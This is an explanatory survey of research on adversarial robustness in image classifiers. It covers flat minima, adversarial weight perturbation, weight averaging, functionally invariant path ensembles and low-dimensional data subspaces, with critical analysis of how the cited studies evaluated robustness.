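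Much of the disagreement comes from the unequal strength of the attacks. At the same nominal budget, an undefended network lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy under FGSM but only 5.5 under the l-infinity attack, which changes most pixels by much less than the budget. Ismalej and colleagues also report results for networks that all faced FGSM at the largest budget:

| Training | Accuracy lost | Relative movement of features |
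|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| On the l-infinity attack | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| On FGSM | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

The training methods rank in the same order by accuracy and by geometry here, but the sizes of the differences don't match. Training on the l-infinity attack reduced feature movement more than half as much as FGSM training did, but reduced the loss of accuracy only about a quarter as much. An image's label changes only if its features cross a decision boundary, which can take a long movement or a very small one, depending on how close they start.

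## What does flatness add to adversarial training?

Training for flat minima alone leaves networks fragile at the usual perturbation sizes. Flatness may still help a network that also trains on attacked images, because adversarial training generalises poorly and flat minima are thought to improve generalisation.

### Robust overfitting

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using 10-step PGD attacks with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. By the end, the network correctly classified 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images. In ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy is always below 10 points.

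Robust accuracy on test images peaked at training pass 103, just after a tenfold cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. It then fell, and longer training makes this decline, called robust overfitting, worse. Under a 20-step PGD attack, robust accuracy averaged 52.8% at its best and 44.4% at the end, while clean accuracy fell by only a point. Early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best moment, preserves about 8 points of robust accuracy.

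The robust loss, meaning the loss on attacked images, deteriorates even more. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, trained a similar network whose robust loss on test images was 1.53 with early stopping and 3.91 without it. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes would give a lower loss of 2.3. The high final loss came mainly from images that the network misclassified even before the attack and had become very confident about.

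### Flatness of the robust loss

Adversarial training minimises the average robust loss ρ(w) over the weights w. Flatness here means that ρ rises little when the weights change, and the clean loss can be flat at weights where ρ is sharp.

Flatness could narrow the gap between robustness on training images and on test images. The two sets give slightly different loss surfaces, so the weights that minimise ρ on the training images usually lie a little way from the minimum for the test images. On a flat surface, this offset raises the test loss only slightly. This argument applies to new images under the same kind of attack, and is no reason to expect protection against larger perturbation budgets or other norms.

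Measuring ρ at new weights requires a new attack, because the worst perturbation depends on the weights. For example, a linear classifier has weights (1, 0.1) and receives the input (1, 0), where a positive score is correct and an attacker may change each value by up to 0.5. The worst perturbation is (−0.5, −0.5), which lowers the score from 1 to 0.45. If the weights change to (1, −0.3), the worst perturbation becomes (−0.5, 0.5), which lowers the score to 0.35. Reusing the old perturbation would give a score of 0.65, making the classifier look more robust than before when it is actually less robust.

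Attack images computed at the original weights and then reused give the correct robust loss there but can only understate it elsewhere, so they make the loss surface look too flat. This is why two earlier studies failed to find the expected link between flatness and robust generalisation, according to Wu, Xia and Wang, who reran PGD at every weight setting. They found that the surface stayed flat until robust accuracy peaked, then sharpened as the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images grew. The pattern held for other architectures, datasets and learning-rate schedules, and for l2 attacks.

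### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) trains for a flat robust loss directly, by adding a second maximisation to the objective:

minimise over w: max ρ(w + v), with the maximum taken over all v such that ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖wₗ‖ in every layer l

All images in a batch share the same weight change v. With γ = 0.005, v can change each layer's weights by at most 0.5% of their norm. The limit is relative so that it still works when the weights are rescaled.

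One training step works as follows:

1. Run 10-step PGD on every image in the batch, using the current weights w.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed, compute the gradient gₗ of their average loss for each layer, and set vₗ = γ‖wₗ‖ gₗ/‖gₗ‖.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the same images at w + v.
4. Take a training step from w + v with this gradient, then subtract v.

In one line, with η for the learning rate:

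w ← (w + v) − η∇L(w + v) − v

Subtracting v undoes the weight change that was chosen to raise the loss and keeps only the training step. Otherwise, every update would leave such a change in the weights. Steps 2 to 4 resemble SAM, but they use attacked images and limit the weight change separately for each layer.

The standard version doesn't recompute the images after step 2, so it slightly understates the robust loss at w + v. Repeating steps 1 and 2 at the new weights brought little improvement, probably because such a small weight change barely alters the worst perturbations. Using 5 or 10 gradient steps to find v didn't help much either. The single-step version adds about 8% to the training time.

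### How much robustness AWP adds

Wu, Xia and Wang first compared PreActResNet-18 networks against 20-step PGD attacks, with γ = 0.01 for AWP. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Dataset and budget | Standard adversarial training, best | Same, last | With AWP, best | Same, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 52.8% | 44.4% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 128/255 | 69.2% | 65.9% | 72.7% | 72.1% |
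| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 27.2% | 20.8% | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| SVHN, l-infinity, 8/255 | 53.4% | 44.5% | 59.1% | 55.9% |

On CIFAR-10 under l-infinity attacks, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) improved robust accuracy by 10 points over standard adversarial training at the end of training, but by less than 3 points over standard adversarial training's best checkpoint. It also lowered clean accuracy at the best checkpoint from 85.6% to 82.0%. Under l2 attacks, clean accuracy rose slightly.

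They then tested larger networks (WideResNets) on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255 and γ = 0.005:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Clean, with AWP | Robust accuracy | Robust, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.07% | 85.57% | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 85.36% | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| Adversarial training after pre-training on other images | 87.89% | 88.33% | 54.92% | 57.39% |
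| TRADES with extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 88.25% | 59.53% | 60.05% |

AWP also improves robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gains. AWP helped least when the network was trained with extra photographs, which already reduce overfitting. The robust accuracies for TRADES with and without extra photographs match the public leaderboard exactly, so they probably come from the original networks, and part of AWP's gain may come from differences in training. The best checkpoints were also chosen using the test results, which somewhat inflates the results for every method.

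Stutz and colleagues independently tested AWP with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AWP raised accuracy against AutoAttack at the end of training from 37.2% to 45.7%. When both networks were stopped early, at a point chosen using separate images, AWP raised accuracy only from 45.4% to 46.4%. They tested on 1,000 images, so a one-point difference could be due to chance. For ordinary adversarial training, then, AWP mostly prevents a loss that early stopping also prevents.

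### When a flatter surface doesn't help

Flatness is linked to the gap between training and test images, which is only half of what determines test performance:

robust accuracy on test images = robust accuracy on training images − gap

A network that gives every image the same label has no gap, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. Early stopping had a milder form of this problem. Of the methods Wu, Xia and Wang compared, it gave the flattest surface and the smallest gap, but not the highest robust accuracy on test images. Training had stopped when the network was right on only about 60% of attacked training images. Raising γ to 0.02 in AWP gave the flattest surface of any setting they tried, but lowered robust accuracy on both training and test images.

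They also replaced AWP's weight changes with random ones. The random changes had to be as long as the weights to make the surface about as flat as AWP did with changes 0.5% as long as the weights. Such large changes made the network hard to train, and its robust accuracy fell.

This result fits poorly with the theory offered for AWP, a PAC-Bayes bound on the robust error of a network with random noise in its weights. The bound contains the average rise in loss under that noise, and AWP controls the worst rise, which is at least as large. But the bound also contains a term that grows as the noise shrinks. For noise as small as AWP's weight changes in a network with 11 million weights, that term is well above 1. An error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound doesn't constrain it, and the case for AWP rests on experiments.

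### Average-case or worst-case flatness?

Wu, Xia and Wang judged flatness from plots. Stutz and colleagues measured it in 74 ResNet-18 networks, all adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 but with different losses, data, learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. They used two measures, both with new attacks at the changed weights:

- **Average-case flatness:** the mean of ρ(w + v) − ρ(w) over ten random weight changes, each up to half as long as the layer's weights.
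- **Worst-case flatness:** the largest rise that PGD can find when it changes the weights and the images together. The weight change is far smaller, with a limit that the paper gives as 0.075% in one place and 0.3% in another.

Lower values mean a flatter surface. For standard adversarial training, the average-case value was 1.2 and the worst-case value was 6.5, even though the worst-case weight changes were more than a hundred times shorter. Doubling or halving the weights of the convolutional layers, which doesn't affect the network's predictions, barely changed either measure. However, the largest Hessian eigenvalue fell from 1,990 to 505 when the weights were doubled and rose to 7,936 when they were halved.

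Average-case flatness had a correlation of 0.85 with robust loss on test images, and a rank correlation of 0.87. Worst-case flatness had a correlation of 0.54, which is evidence against the claim that the worst weight changes matter most. Average-case flatness of the clean loss had a correlation of only 0.27.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, partly because the worst-case measure is noisy. Retraining the standard network changed it from 6.5 to 5.1, and such noise weakens any correlation. Also, a good way to measure flatness may not be a good way to train for it. Training on worst-case weight changes, as AWP does, lowered the average-case value from 1.2 to 0.35, while training on random changes hardly helped.

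### Does flatness cause robustness?

Much of the correlation between flatness and robustness reflects how far each network had overfitted, since Stutz and colleagues measured most networks at the end of training. They grouped 19 representative methods by robust accuracy. The most robust group averaged 45.7% under AutoAttack and the least robust 39.0%, with average-case flatness values of 0.40 and 1.21. With early stopping, the same groups averaged 46.4% and 45.6%, so nearly all of the difference in robustness disappeared.

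The correlation is also with robust loss, which can fall without much change in robust accuracy. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be less confident, cut robust loss from 3.91 to 2.12 and the average-case value from 1.22 to 0.65, but raised robust accuracy by only 1.6 points. Confidence is probably a common cause, because it affects both robust loss and how much that loss changes when the weights change.

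Some networks did not follow the trend. AWP with a very small γ of 0.001 raised robust accuracy from 37.2% to 41.3%, even though the surface was sharper by both measures than with standard adversarial training. Training with batches of 8 images also raised robust accuracy despite a sharper surface.

The eight published RobustBench models in the study are a more serious exception. As a group, they were flatter and more robust than the team's own networks, and Stutz and colleagues count this as confirmation. But within the group, the flatter models tended to have higher robust loss. The correlation, calculated from the paper's tables, is −0.84, or −0.78 without the flattest model. Eight models with different architectures and training methods are too few to establish a reverse trend, but they show that flatness isn't a reliable way to rank good robust models.

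AWP provides better evidence of cause than any correlation because it deliberately changes flatness. But it also makes the network fit its training images less closely. In the ResNet-18 comparison, robust accuracy on training images was 57% with AWP and 89% without it. AutoAugment, which distorts the training images heavily and doesn't aim at flatness, had robust accuracy of 52% on training images and 46.0% on test images, slightly above AWP's 45.7% on test images. A flatter surface may therefore be partly a by-product of weaker fitting.

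### Weight averaging

Weight averaging is another way to look for the middle of a flat region. Training tends to wander around a minimum, so the average of recent weights may lie closer to its centre than the latest weights do. The network under test uses a running average, updated after every training step:

w̄ ← τw̄ + (1 − τ)w

With τ = 0.9975, the average covers roughly the last 400 steps, or about one pass through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. Averaging during training doesn't alter the updates to w. Gowal and colleagues had already found that weight averaging can improve robust generalisation.

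In tests by Stutz and colleagues, this setting raised AutoAttack accuracy from 37.2% to 40.0% at the end of training, and from 45.4% to 47.0% with early stopping. Shorter averages did less well. With early stopping, the other three values of τ gave 42.0% to 45.8%, and two of them were below the network without averaging. Averaging also didn't make the surface flatter, as all four average-case values were slightly higher than the baseline's 1.22. Averaging may help, but these results don't show that flatness is the reason.

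### Large training steps

The step size η also affects sharpness (here the largest Hessian eigenvalue). Near a minimum with curvature λ, a step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots and lands farther from the minimum than it started. In ordinary training with a constant step size, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays near it.

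In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) adversarially trained four types of network on CIFAR-10, using gradient descent on the full training set. Sharpness first rose, then oscillated with a downward trend and could end far below 2/η, where η is the step size. When they replaced the attacks with small random changes to the images, sharpness evolved much as in ordinary training, so the decline depends on the perturbations being adversarial.

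A model with two weights, a and b, suggests why. It outputs b(a + z) for an input z, and should output 0 at z = 0. Without an attacker, a = 0 is a perfect solution even if b is large, which makes the output change quickly with z. An attacker who can move z by c can make the output as large as (|a| + c)|b|, which is zero only if b = 0. Training against this attacker moves b towards 0. The curvature there is (|a| + c)², which ends up far below 2/η if the steps and c are small. The final model is flat and perfectly robust, but only because it ignores its input, which a real classifier can't do.

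Feng and Paudice held the attack images fixed when they computed the Hessian, which is standard practice because differentiating through the attack would take too much compute. Their values can therefore understate the curvature of ρ. They also don't report robust accuracy for their main experiments, so it is unclear whether the drop in sharpness improved robustness.

The downward trend seems to conflict with the sharpening that accompanies robust overfitting. The fixed images and the constant step size may each explain part of the difference. Cutting the learning rate tenfold raises the sharpness limit 2/η tenfold, which would allow a much sharper surface just when overfitting usually begins.

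Feng and Paudice proved that if some linear classifier can withstand every permitted attack on the training data, adversarial training of a linear classifier with any constant step size converges to the same direction, the one with the largest margin under attack. Convergence can be extremely slow, with an error that shrinks like ln ln t / ln t after t steps. This ratio is still 0.19 after a million steps.

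### Fine-tuning vision-language models

*The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) adapts AWP to fine-tuning CLIP. Its method, GRACE, uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. GRACE searches for harmful weight changes of the same low-rank form, and allows more varied changes in layers where the loss curves more sharply. An additional loss keeps image features similar across clean images, attacked images and perturbed weights.

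In the experiments, a CLIP vision transformer was fine-tuned on ImageNet and attacked with perturbations of at most 4/255 in l-infinity norm. TeCoA and PMG-AFT are earlier methods of adversarial fine-tuning.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 52.5% | 24.4% |
| PMG-AFT | 58.2% | 26.8% |
| GRACE | 74.2% | 25.4% |

GRACE kept nearly all of the clean accuracy and was about as robust as the earlier methods. The paper reports that it had the highest average adversarial score, 22.4 against 19.6 for PMG-AFT. But accuracy on unattacked photographs from two collections of naturally difficult images makes up a quarter of that average. Without that part, GRACE scores 22.4 and PMG-AFT 22.6.

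The experiments also don't isolate the effect of flatness. The same step both added weight perturbation to LoRA and introduced attacked images into training, which would have raised the adversarial score anyway. The average score rose from 8.2 to 17.2, or to 22.2 when the method adapted the perturbation to each layer. TeCoA combined with LoRA reached 22.5 without weight perturbation, though its clean accuracy was only 60.0%.

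If weight perturbation helps here, it is therefore more likely to improve clean accuracy than robustness. Even that is uncertain, because GRACE also trains on clean images. Chopra and colleagues attacked the networks only with AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD, so the full set of attacks could lower the measured robust accuracy. A clearer test would train GRACE with the same images and losses but without the weight perturbation.

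## What are functionally invariant paths, and what did they achieve against attacks?

A defender can also move a trained network's weights in directions that barely change its answers on ordinary images, without aiming for flatness. Guruprasad Raghavan, Matt Thomson and colleagues at Caltech described a method for this in *Engineering flexible machine learning systems by traversing functionally-invariant paths* (2022), which appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in October 2024.

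Caltech's *New algorithm enables neural networks to learn continuously* presents functionally invariant paths mainly as a way to teach a network new tasks without making it forget old ones. It traces the idea to research on how birds relearn their songs after a brain injury. The method was also tested against adversarial examples, as one of several applications.

### Measuring a weight change by its effect on the outputs

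Suppose someone changes a network's weights w by a small amount u. To first order, the outputs for an image x become

f(x; w + u) ≈ f(x; w) + J(x)u

J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each output and one column for each weight. Each entry gives the rate at which that output changes with that weight. The squared length of the change in outputs is therefore

‖J(x)u‖² = uᵀ J(x)ᵀJ(x) u

Averaging over N training images gives a single matrix, the metric:

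g = (1/N) × Σ J(xᵢ)ᵀJ(xᵢ)

The average squared change in the outputs is then about uᵀgu. This serves as a squared distance between two nearby networks. It is small when the networks produce similar outputs on the training images, even if their weights differ quite a bit.

The metric adds up squared changes, so changes on different images can't cancel out as they can in the loss Hessian. Computing it also requires no labels.

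For a network with 15 million weights, about the size of a common CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16, g would have 225 trillion entries, but nobody has to store it. Jθ is approximately the change in the outputs when the weights move by θ, so running the network before and after a small move is enough to estimate θᵀgθ.

### What near-zero eigenvalues mean

The eigenvalues of g are never negative. If λᵢ is the eigenvalue for direction i and cᵢ is how far the weights move in that direction, the change in outputs is

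uᵀgu = Σ cᵢ²λᵢ

Moving along a direction with a near-zero eigenvalue hardly affects the outputs, while moving the same distance along a direction with a large eigenvalue can ruin the network. *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks* (Raghavan, Li and Thomson, 2020) uses 0.001 as the threshold between the two. In VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, fewer than one direction in 10,000 had an eigenvalue above that threshold.

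They then moved the weights a distance of 1 in random directions. Accuracy started at 91% and stayed between 88% and 91%. Moving the weights the same distance along the directions with large eigenvalues cut accuracy to 13%, and the network labelled most images as automobiles. A small network trained on MNIST started at 98% accuracy and stayed at or above 97.2% after random changes, but fell to 70% after a chosen change.

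A near-zero eigenvalue means that a step in that direction changes the outputs little on average, but the change can still be large on some images. For example, an eigenvalue of 0.001 is compatible with a unit step that changes the outputs by a full unit on 50 of the 50,000 training images and leaves them unchanged on the rest. The eigenvalue also depends on which images are included in the average. If a designer estimates g for ten outputs from 100 images, at most 1,000 eigenvalues can be above zero, and many steps that look harmless may change the outputs on the remaining images.

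We also can't tell from the eigenvalue why a direction is free. For the linear classifier with one useless input, the metric has a zero eigenvalue for w₂, yet changing w₂ can make the classifier much more or less robust. The rescaling example f(x) = a · max(0, bx) also has a zero eigenvalue at a = b = 1, in the direction that raises a and lowers b together, but moving along the curve ab = 1 doesn't change any adversarial example.

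### Choosing each step

In the group's 2020 papers, a step θ has to balance two aims. It should change the outputs as little as possible, and it should bring the network closer to a second goal. With v for the direction of that goal, each step solves

minimise over θ: θᵀgθ − β θᵀv, subject to θᵀθ ≤ 0.01

The constant β sets how much the second goal counts, and the constraint limits the step to a length of 0.1. This goal can be a particular set of weights, in which case v points towards it, or a second loss, in which case v points in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

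The solution shows how the metric steers the network. With vᵢ for the part of v that lies along eigenvector i, the step in that direction is

θᵢ = β vᵢ / (2(λᵢ + μ))

where μ is a number, zero or larger, that keeps the step within its length limit. If μ is 0.01, the network moves 101 times as far along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0 as along one with an eigenvalue of 1, given the same pull from v. The step therefore follows the second goal mostly where doing so is cheap.

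Without a second objective, β is zero, and the best solution would be not to move at all. The problem then needs a step of fixed length s:

minimise over θ: θᵀgθ, subject to θᵀθ = s²

The solution is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. In a large network, millions of directions have an eigenvalue of zero on the training data, so they all solve the problem equally well. The one the solver returns depends on something unrelated to robustness, such as its random starting point.

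Directions that were free before a step may not be free after it, so the method recomputes the metric at the new weights after each step. In the rescaling example, starting at a = b = 1, raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 changes the output at x = 1 from 1 to 0.99. Ten such steps in a straight line lead to a = 2 and b = 0, where the output is 0. Recomputing the direction before every step leaves the output at about 0.93 after ten steps of the same length. Shorter steps would follow the curve more closely.

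A whole path γ(t) from one network to another has a total cost, which adds up the change in outputs along the way:

cost = ∫ γ′(t)ᵀ g γ′(t) dt, with g evaluated at each point of the path

The shortest path, as measured by g, is called a geodesic. Finding it exactly means solving a differential equation that contains the inverse of g, which doesn't exist when some of g's eigenvalues are zero. The number of terms required also grows with the cube of the number of weights. The step-by-step method is a practical approximation that can produce several paths, from which the user keeps the shortest.

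### What a second objective does

Raghavan and Thomson (2020), in *Sparsifying networks by traversing Geodesics*, used the second objective to remove parts of a network. They moved a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10 toward any network with 50 of the first layer's filters set to zero. Following the path to such a network took 10 passes through the training data, while alternately deleting filters and retraining took 70 and gave a less accurate result.

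The second objective can also be another task. A network trained on handwritten digits classified them with 99% accuracy, but this fell to 10% after it learned to classify pictures of clothing. Raghavan and Thomson instead trained a separate network on the clothing and followed a path towards it from the digit network, measuring output changes on the digits. Some networks along the path reached 80% accuracy on both tasks. They still lost 19 points on the digits because the path has to balance preserving the outputs on the digits with moving towards the clothing network.

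### The test against adversarial examples

The robustness experiment used a VGG-16 that correctly classified 92% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 37% of images perturbed with PGD. The Caltech team followed a path from trained weights without a second objective, took ten networks from it and combined them into an ensemble. The ensemble adds up the ten networks' softmax probabilities for each class and picks the class with the highest total.

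Raghavan (2023), in *Engineering Artificial Systems with Natural Intelligence*, lists greater adversarial robustness among the method's second objectives. But in this experiment nothing steered the path towards robustness, so any benefit had to come from combining networks that happened to differ.

The comparison included two other kinds of ensemble. Fast geometric ensembling collects networks during a single training run by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. ADP trains its members together and rewards them for assigning different probabilities to the incorrect classes.

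| Classifier | Accuracy on the PGD images |
|---|---|
| Single VGG-16 | 37% |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 41.7% |
| ADP | 43.84% |
| Ten networks from the path | 55.61% |

Ten independently trained networks also did worse than the path ensemble.

The team attributes the result to two properties of the networks along the path. The networks are diverse, meaning they respond differently to the same perturbed image, so one perturbation is less likely to fool most of them. They also have low coherence with the surrogate, which roughly means that the input changes that damage the surrogate most differ from those that damage these networks most.

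### What the result measures

The main limitation is that the attacker computed the images on a surrogate, so the 55.61% figure measures resistance to a transfer attack. Low coherence explains why those images failed, but it is no reason to think that images computed on the ensemble itself would fail too.

*Engineering flexible machine learning systems by traversing functionally-invariant paths*, as revised in September 2023, does not state the perturbation budget or the number of PGD steps, and it reports no attack on the whole ensemble. Without knowing the budget, we can't compare the figure with those on public leaderboards.

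The single network's score of 37% suggests that the attack was fairly mild. The ordinarily trained network of Wei and colleagues did about as well against white-box PGD at an l-infinity budget of only 1/255. If the images were computed on the VGG-16 itself, the budget was therefore probably small or the attack weak. The table would also be comparing a white-box result for the single network with transfer results for the ensembles, which would make the gain from 37% to 55.61% hard to interpret. If they were computed on another network, the budget may have been larger, but then even the single network faced only a transfer attack.

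The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues is a fairer comparison for transferred images. It lost only about one percentage point of accuracy to images computed on an ordinarily trained copy, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Unless the Caltech team allowed much larger perturbations, the path ensemble was far less robust even to this easier kind of attack.

The baselines are also weak. Separately trained networks tend to share weaknesses, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn in *To Tackle Adversarial Transferability* that transferred examples can seriously reduce an ensemble's performance. Tramèr and colleagues broke ADP along with twelve other defences. A method could therefore beat these baselines on transferred images and still have no robustness to a white-box attack.

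Another useful baseline would be ten copies of the starting network with random changes to their weights. In VGG-11, a random change of length 1 did little harm because nearly all directions have tiny eigenvalues. If randomly changed copies resisted the transferred images as well as the path networks did, the metric would be unnecessary. The path networks may well do better, since a network can move much further from its starting weights along the path before accuracy suffers, but this comparison is needed to confirm it.

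### Why diversity is weak evidence

Hsu and colleagues give the argument from diversity a mathematical basis. They prove that if an odd number of models make independent errors on an attacked image, and each is wrong less than half the time, the chance that the majority is wrong falls exponentially as models are added. For example, if each model is wrong 40% of the time, a majority vote of 11 models is wrong 25% of the time, and a vote of 101 models only 2%. Voting increases the error rate when each model is wrong more than half the time. At the single VGG-16's error rate of 63%, a majority vote of 11 models would be wrong 82% of the time.

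Adding probabilities, as the path ensemble does, can work better than this, because the fooled networks may be unsure or may favour different wrong classes. It would help to know how often each of the ten networks was wrong by itself. If most of them classified the images correctly alone, the attack transferred poorly and the ensemble contributed little.

More importantly, the networks' errors can be close to independent only when the attack doesn't target them together. An attacker who knows all ten networks searches for an image on which they fail together. Hsu and colleagues extend the result to correlated errors, but the protection then depends on the correlation staying low under the attack used.

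*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) measures how much the weaknesses of an ensemble's members overlap. For very small steps, half of all directions in input space lower a given network's confidence in the right answer. The paper's gradient diversity rating is the share of directions that lower every network's confidence at once, averaged over the test images. A rating of zero is best.

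For two networks whose gradients are at right angles, a quarter of all directions harm both. For ten networks whose gradients are all at right angles to one another, 1 in 1,024 directions harms all ten. A random perturbation would seldom harm them all, and neither would one computed from a surrogate network with unrelated gradients. But as long as none of the ten gradients is a combination of the others, which is normally true with 3,072 input values, at least one direction harms all ten, and an attacker who has the weights can calculate it directly. Averaging over networks might still, in principle, increase the size of the perturbation the attacker needs.

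In an earlier experiment with a similar design, *A Generative Model for Sampling High-Performance and Diverse Weights for Neural Networks* (2019) trained one network to generate the weights of many others. Adversarial examples were computed on one generated network, the surrogate, with a single gradient step and then tested on an ensemble of 100 more from the same generator. The experiment covered a range of perturbation sizes, which is more informative than a single score, and its surrogate was closely related to the ensemble, as a well-informed attacker's would be. However, the examples were computed against the surrogate alone, not against the 100 networks together.

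### What a white-box test would require

A proper test would start from the ten final networks and compute gradients through their combined output. With pᵢ for the probability that network i gives the correct class, the gradient of the ensemble's cross-entropy is a weighted average:

∇(−log Σ pᵢ) = Σ wᵢ ∇(−log pᵢ), with wᵢ = pᵢ / Σ pⱼ

Networks that are already fooled have a small pᵢ and therefore a small weight, so the attack concentrates on those that still answer correctly. This helps the attacker unless all ten networks are so confident that their gradients vanish. In case they do, the attacker should also try averaging the networks' scores before the softmax and using AutoAttack's scale-invariant loss, then check each resulting image on the real ensemble.

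With ten networks, each attack step takes about ten times as much computation, which is feasible for images of this size. The test should attack the starting network, ten independently trained networks and ten randomly changed copies in the same way. Every network in the comparison was trained without attacked images, so accuracy at 8/255 is likely to be near zero, and a result well above that would need closer checks.

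The transfer test also needs a stronger version. Because the method is published, an attacker without the weights could train a VGG-16, build a path ensemble from it and use all ten networks together as the surrogate. Adversarial images made this way might transfer much better than those made against a single network, since they would have to fool ten different networks.

No independent replication of the original test, and no white-box attack on a path ensemble, seems to have been published.

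## When does moving along an invariant direction remove a weakness, and when does it only move it?

Take again the linear classifier with one useless input, now with the score

x₁ + c · x₂

The data are two points, (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1. Each point is at distance 1/√(1 + c²) from the decision boundary, so changing c alters this distance even though it moves the weights along an invariant direction.

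With c = 3, the boundary is 0.316 from (1, 0), and an attacker can change that point's label by moving it 0.35 towards the boundary, to about (0.89, −0.33). If the defender then changes c to −3, the score at the attacked point rises to 1.89, so the old attack makes the classifier more confident in the correct label. But the boundary is still 0.316 from (1, 0), and moving the point to about (0.89, 0.33) now changes its label, so changing c to −3 has only moved the weakness. Setting c to 0 removes it, because the boundary is then 1 away from both points, the largest distance any classifier can keep from both.

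The table compares new attacks with the old one, which always moves the point in the direction that works best against c = 3.

| Classifier | Shortest new attack | Length the old attack needs |
|---|---|---|
| c = 3 | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| c = 2 | 0.447 | 0.452 |
| c = 0 | 1 | 3.16 |
| c = −3 | 0.316 | never succeeds |
| Average of the scores for c = 3 and c = −3 | 1 | 3.16 |
| Average of the scores for c = 3 and c = 2 | 0.371 | 0.372 |

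A transfer test measures only the last column, so it would rank c = −3 above c = 0, although c = −3 is exactly as fragile as the original classifier.

Averaging the scores for c = 3 and c = −3 improves robustness, because the x₂ terms cancel and leave the score x₁. Averaging the two classifiers' probabilities gives the same decision boundary. Averaging the scores for c = 3 and c = 2 gives a classifier that is slightly more robust than the one with c = 3 but less robust than the one with c = 2.

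A method that only preserves outputs on the data does not favor c = 0 over c = −3 or c = 10. If a functionally invariant path started at c = 3 and its ten networks had values of c spread evenly from 3 to 4, their average would be 3.5 and the distance 0.275, less than at the start. To find c = 0, the defender needs a criterion that depends on outputs away from the data. One such criterion comes from adding random noise of standard deviation σ to x₂ during training. With squared error, this adds c²σ² to the average loss, a term that is smallest at c = 0.

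### Weights that training leaves unchanged

Ordinary training would leave c at its initial value in this example, because the gradient of the loss with respect to c is a multiple of x₂, which is zero at both data points.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the same thing happens in a network with one hidden layer:

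N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x)

The network has d inputs and m hidden neurons, and the sign of N(x) gives the label. The data lie in a subspace, and ℓ is the number of dimensions outside it. Each entry of wᵢ starts as a random Gaussian value with variance 1/d, while each uᵢ stays fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m. The gradient for wᵢ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so training changes wᵢ only within the data subspace and leaves the part outside it at its random starting value.

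These leftover weights have no effect on the data, but they make the network sensitive to changes that leave the subspace. If k neurons are active at an input, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) the part of the input gradient outside the subspace has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

When half the neurons are active and the data fill only a tiny share of the dimensions, this is about 0.5. Suppose the network has 3,072 inputs of typical size 1, so the input vector has a length of about 55. Suppose also that the network's output is 5, which gives a logistic loss below 0.007. If the gradient stayed constant, a step of at most 10 outside the subspace would bring the output to zero.

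The gradient can change as the input moves, so Melamed and colleagues also proved that a successful perturbation exists. It has the same direction for every input in the subspace, though its length varies. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) · ln(m²d), which they describe as a technical limitation. For an input with 3,072 dimensions, this allows no more than eight hidden neurons. The bound on the perturbation's length is also loose. If a quarter of the neurons are active and push the output towards the other label, the bound is about 45 times the network's output, which for an output of 5 is longer than the input. The theorem shows how the perturbation scales with dimension, but it is too weak to predict how fragile a particular network will be.

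The cause suggests two remedies, both of which move the network along invariant directions towards the equivalent of c = 0. The first is to reduce the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1/√d to 1/(d√2). This limits the outside part of the gradient to 1/√d, so an attacker needs a perturbation about as large as the input. The second is l2 regularisation, which adds ½λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. With learning rate η, every training step then multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ. For 3,072 inputs, matching the smaller start means shrinking the leftover weights about 78-fold, which takes about 87,000 steps with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, or 223 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

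In small experiments, Melamed and colleagues trained networks on seven points along a line in two dimensions and on 25 points in a plane in three dimensions. With standard training, the decision boundary ran close to the data. Smaller starting weights or regularisation moved it farther away, and a five-layer network behaved the same way.

They also trained three-layer networks on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere placed in 784 dimensions, and on MNIST digits projected onto 32 directions. They used PGD to change the networks' predicted labels for 200 points. With smaller starting weights in the first layer, the attack needed larger perturbations, both when it had to stay outside the data subspace and when it could move freely. When it had to stay inside the subspace, the starting weights made almost no difference. The remedy therefore removes one source of weakness but leaves those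 within the data subspace almost unchanged.

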